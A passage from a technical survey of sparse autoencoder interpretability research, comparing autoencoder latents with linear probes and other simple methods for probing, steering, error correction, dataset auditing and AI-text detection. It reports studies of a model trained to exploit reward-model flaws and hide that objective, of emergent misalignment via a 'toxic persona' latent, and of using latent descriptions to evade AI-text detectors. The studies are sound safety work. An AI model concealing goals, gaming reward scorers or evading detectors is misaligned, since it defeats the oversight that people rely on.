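These results contributed to the team's decision to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though Smith and colleagues said the probing results alone would not have been enough. They also cited other groups' failures at probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge, and the known flaws of dictionaries, such as absorption. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which autoencoders beat simple methods. They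 still expected autoencoders to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

### Why a labelled probe has the advantage

A linear probe scores an activation $x$ as $w \cdot x + b$, and training can point $w$ in any direction. The score of an SAE probe is

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i z_i, \qquad z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $S$ is the chosen set of latents. Training the probe sets only the weights $c_i$ and the offset $b$. The encoder vectors $e_i$ stay as they were, and nobody chose them with this task in mind.

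Suppose an example counts as positive if $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ is above 1, and the only relevant latent equals $x_1$. The activations $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ are positive, and $(1, 0)$ is negative. A linear probe with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ classifies all three correctly. The latent's values are 2, 0 and 1, so no cutoff separates the positive examples from the negative one. Adding a second latent equal to $x_2$ would solve the problem, but only if the dictionary has one and the selection step picks it.

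An encoder's thresholds could also help in principle, because a ReLU can recover overlapping features that a linear readout can't. In the comparisons, this benefit rarely seems to outweigh the lost directions and the reconstruction error.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the DeepMind post, thought that such experiments provide little evidence about a dictionary's quality. Even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable parts, a classifier restricted to a few of those parts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers in general work better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that a small gap would not have bothered him, but that such a large one suggests the latents are not the right concepts for the task.

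Another commenter in the discussion with Marks noted that a linear probe learns whatever the labels define. The model's own concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the human one, in which case a good dictionary would find the model's version and score worse than the probe. A better test of a dictionary would then be whether it predicts something the model does, such as refusing. This is a fair point about what the latents represent, but it doesn't help someone who needs a detector for harmful requests.

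Sometimes the target concept is known but no labels can separate it from another concept, as when every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. In SHIFT, a person reads descriptions of the latents that a profession classifier depends on and removes the gender-related latents. Marks, who helped develop the method, considers this a fairer use of interpretability than sparse probing. He also acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well on the same task, so the argument for SHIFT depends on harder problems where no list of words would be enough.

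### Steering towards a known concept

To steer with a latent, researchers clamp it or add its decoder vector to the activation. The simplest alternative is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. This method needs some labelled text but no dictionary.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others, tested detection and steering on Gemma 2 models. Plain prompting steered the models best, and difference in means was among the best methods for detection. Autoencoder latents were not competitive at either task.

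A more recent benchmark, CLaS-Bench, measures whether an edit makes Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying on topic. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from the activations and 42.3 when computed from autoencoder latents. The two versions edited different layers, 20 and 25, so the choice of layer could explain some of the gap.

The main reply to these results is that researchers had picked the wrong latents. They usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, which shows what its encoder vector detects, but steering depends on what its decoder vector adds to the model's activations. A latent that fires on the word "cake" may not make the model talk about cake. Arad and others reported in 2025 that steering improved two- to threefold when they discarded latents with little effect on the relevant output, which made autoencoders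 competitive with some supervised methods. A low steering score may therefore reflect the selection method as well as the dictionary. But this selection adds a step that difference in means doesn't need.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether latents that predict a model's mistakes can also correct them. Two Gemma 3 models answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Classifiers trained on latents at the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.715.

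A latent may predict errors for trivial reasons, such as firing when the correct option is labelled A. The researchers therefore asked each question with different layouts and answer orders. They dropped latents whose activity depended strongly on the answer letter, the layout, the order of the options or the topic. Of about 81,000 candidates, 2,205 passed this filter and the others, and they kept the 300 with the best evidence.

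They then looked at what each latent writes. If $d$ is a latent's decoder vector, $z$ its activation, and $u_{right}$ and $u_{wrong}$ are the output directions for the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, its direct effect on the choice is about

$$z\; d \cdot (u_{right} - u_{wrong})$$

With $z = 2$, $d \cdot u_{right} = 0.3$ and $d \cdot u_{wrong} = 0.1$, the latent adds 0.4 to the correct answer's lead. This step left 55 latents. The researchers edited them one at a time, setting each to zero, its average or a higher value. For comparison, they made the same edits to random active latents. They also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements with latents.

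| Latents edited | Tokens edited | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | Question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected | Last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 |
| Random | Last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 |
| HalluSAE | Last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 |

Editing the selected latents on the question and options corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. The difference is statistically reliable, so the selection did find more influential latents. But the edits made as many right answers wrong as they corrected, and changing the layout or order of the options could reverse an edit's effect.

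HalluSAE's latents shifted the model's preference between answers about ten times as much as the selected latents did, but didn't correct significantly more answers. More than 95% of HalluSAE's latents failed the test for trivial causes. They predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for a classifier built from random latents. Good prediction on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the source of the errors.

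Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited only one latent at a time, in two small models. Editing latents individually would miss a mistake that depends on many of them together.

### Searching without a known target

A dictionary provides thousands of candidate properties, and users can look for those that differ between two sets of texts, or between a model's normal and abnormal behaviour. Peng and others argued in 2025 that autoencoders should be used for this purpose, and that simpler methods should handle concepts people can already name.

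*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes an example by Movva and others, who looked for latents that predict how people respond to a text. News that expressed surprise or shock tended to get more engagement, and restaurant reviews that mentioned food safety tended to give lower ratings. The second finding is unsurprising, but the method found it without anyone having to propose it first. Testing so many latents also produces false positives. If 100,000 latents have no connection to the outcome, a test with a 1% false positive rate will still flag about 1,000 of them, so any hypothesis needs checking on new text.

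Several teams found mistakes in their own data this way. When Smith and colleagues compared their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the latents that best separated them responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting questions. The team fixed this before running the comparison described above, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

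Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. One latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. But a linear probe also revealed this flaw. When the researchers ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

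The same study used a latent for ungrammatical text to check CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or not. Many of the sentences it flagged were labelled "grammatical" but were clearly ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them. An ordinary linear probe also pointed to the mislabelled sentences. The latent matched the language models' verdict on the mislabelled sentences far more often than the probe did, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

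Auditing a model for hidden goals is harder. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

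This is good evidence that latents can contribute to an investigation, but they were not necessary. Marks, who co-led the study, says semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, was a good baseline. He concludes that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had thought. An auditor can use semantic search only with access to the training data.

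OpenAI's best-known discovery with latents concerns emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on many subjects. In 2025 Wang and others compared the latents of GPT-4o before and after such training. Among the latents that had become more active, the most important was one that responded to text by morally questionable characters, which they called a toxic persona latent. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. The result suggests that narrow training brought out a character type the model had already learned to represent.

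Simpler methods can find at least part of this. In the comparison by Kassem and colleagues, the Activation Difference Lens, which only averages activations, did about as well as their crosscoder at identifying training on harmful advice. A description such as "toxic persona" adds a hypothesis about what the change means, which an averaged vector doesn't provide unless another tool translates the vector into words.

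### Detectors that people can inspect

A dictionary may also be useful when a classifier's output needs to be explained. Detectors of AI-written text now influence decisions about student essays and job applications, and a person accused of using AI can't easily contest a score with no explanation. Dugan and colleagues built a detector from latents with readable descriptions.

The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 2B, encoded the activations at four layers and took each latent's highest value in the text. Google's Gemini language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to rank new texts by how strongly the latent should fire. The researchers kept only latents whose predicted and real rankings correlated at 0.7 or higher, and trained a logistic regression on them.

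The table gives F1 scores as percentages for detectors trained on 610,000 texts from people and 41 language models. The last two columns show results on collections that differ from the training data.

| Detector | Similar text | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Measures of writing style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Latents of the original Gemma | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
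| The same, with autoencoders trained further on this kind of text | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The fine-tuned model was best on familiar text, but latents of the original model generalised better. This doesn't establish an exception to the results on probing, because the comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the original model's activations. Kantamneni's results suggest that such a probe would do at least as well as the latents. The latents' advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from the autoencoder.

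Readable latents also helped show why one dataset was easy. On a collection of academic peer reviews, every trained detector, including the one based on writing style, was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 99.6 or more on reviews by GPT-4o. One latent, for double colons after bold headings, fired on 54,293 AI-written reviews and 11 human ones. Another, for "seem" or "seems" in an opinion, fired on 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI-written ones. A detector that depends on double colons will stop working once a model formats its text differently, but someone who reads the list of latents can decide to remove that cue.

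To test whether the descriptions matched what the detector used, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one described property at a time. For the peer reviews, the change in the detector's score correlated with the latent's calculated importance at about 0.8. For the more varied texts, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.62.

The same explanations help people evade detection. Asking Gemini to make a text sound more human fooled the detectors at most 8.7% of the time. Giving it the list of active latents and letting it revise three times raised the rate to between 60% and 100%. The descriptions are also less exact than their scores suggest. In an informal check, about half were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello" would get a perfect score as a "Tom" latent if every "Tom" in the data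 followed "Hello".

### What laboratories use alongside dictionaries

After its negative results, the DeepMind team planned to compare models and to study reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive. It also concluded that linear probes worked well enough, and needed little enough compute, to monitor deployed models for unsafe behaviour. Its later work fits the division between known and unknown targets, since *Gemma Scope 2* is meant for exploration and the text detectors use latents because people can read them. Anthropic's model diffing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also an investigation.

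A newer alternative is to train a language model to describe activations in words. In LatentQA (included in Barez and colleagues' survey), one model receives another's activation and a question, such as what the user wants, and answers it in words. Researchers don't have to search through thousands of latents, and can ask about combinations that no single latent represents. In December 2025, Karvonen and others reported that models trained this way matched or beat earlier methods of reading a model's internals on four tasks. These included uncovering information that a model had been trained to hide.

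But a fluent answer can be false, and it doesn't give the user a direction to ablate. With a latent, the user can at least look up the text that activates it and measure the effect of switching it off. An investigator could use a description in words to form a guess quickly, then test the guess with latents or probes.

### Cells and images

The same tools work on models of other data, though the evidence so far is mostly case studies. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained transcoders on a model that identifies a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder raised the loss substantially, from 2.48 to 4.63, though removing the layers raised it to 12.67. Only 7 of 20 randomly chosen latents corresponded to a gene or gene family, and many of the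 others responded to fragments of gene names. The circuit traced for a cell from the lining of an artery included three genes known to be important in such cells, but much of it was hard to interpret. For images, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders on FLUX.1, a model that turns text into pictures in several steps. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs as well as autoencoders did, or slightly better. When the model gave an object its usual colour instead of the requested one, the researchers used attribution graphs to choose which latents to edit. Judges who did not know which edit they were seeing found that this corrected the colour more often than editing the target latent alone. It also ruined the object less often than editing latents that were merely active at the same time. This is one of the few direct tests in which a graph led to a better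 intervention than a simpler way of choosing latents, though all the methods compared used the same dictionary.
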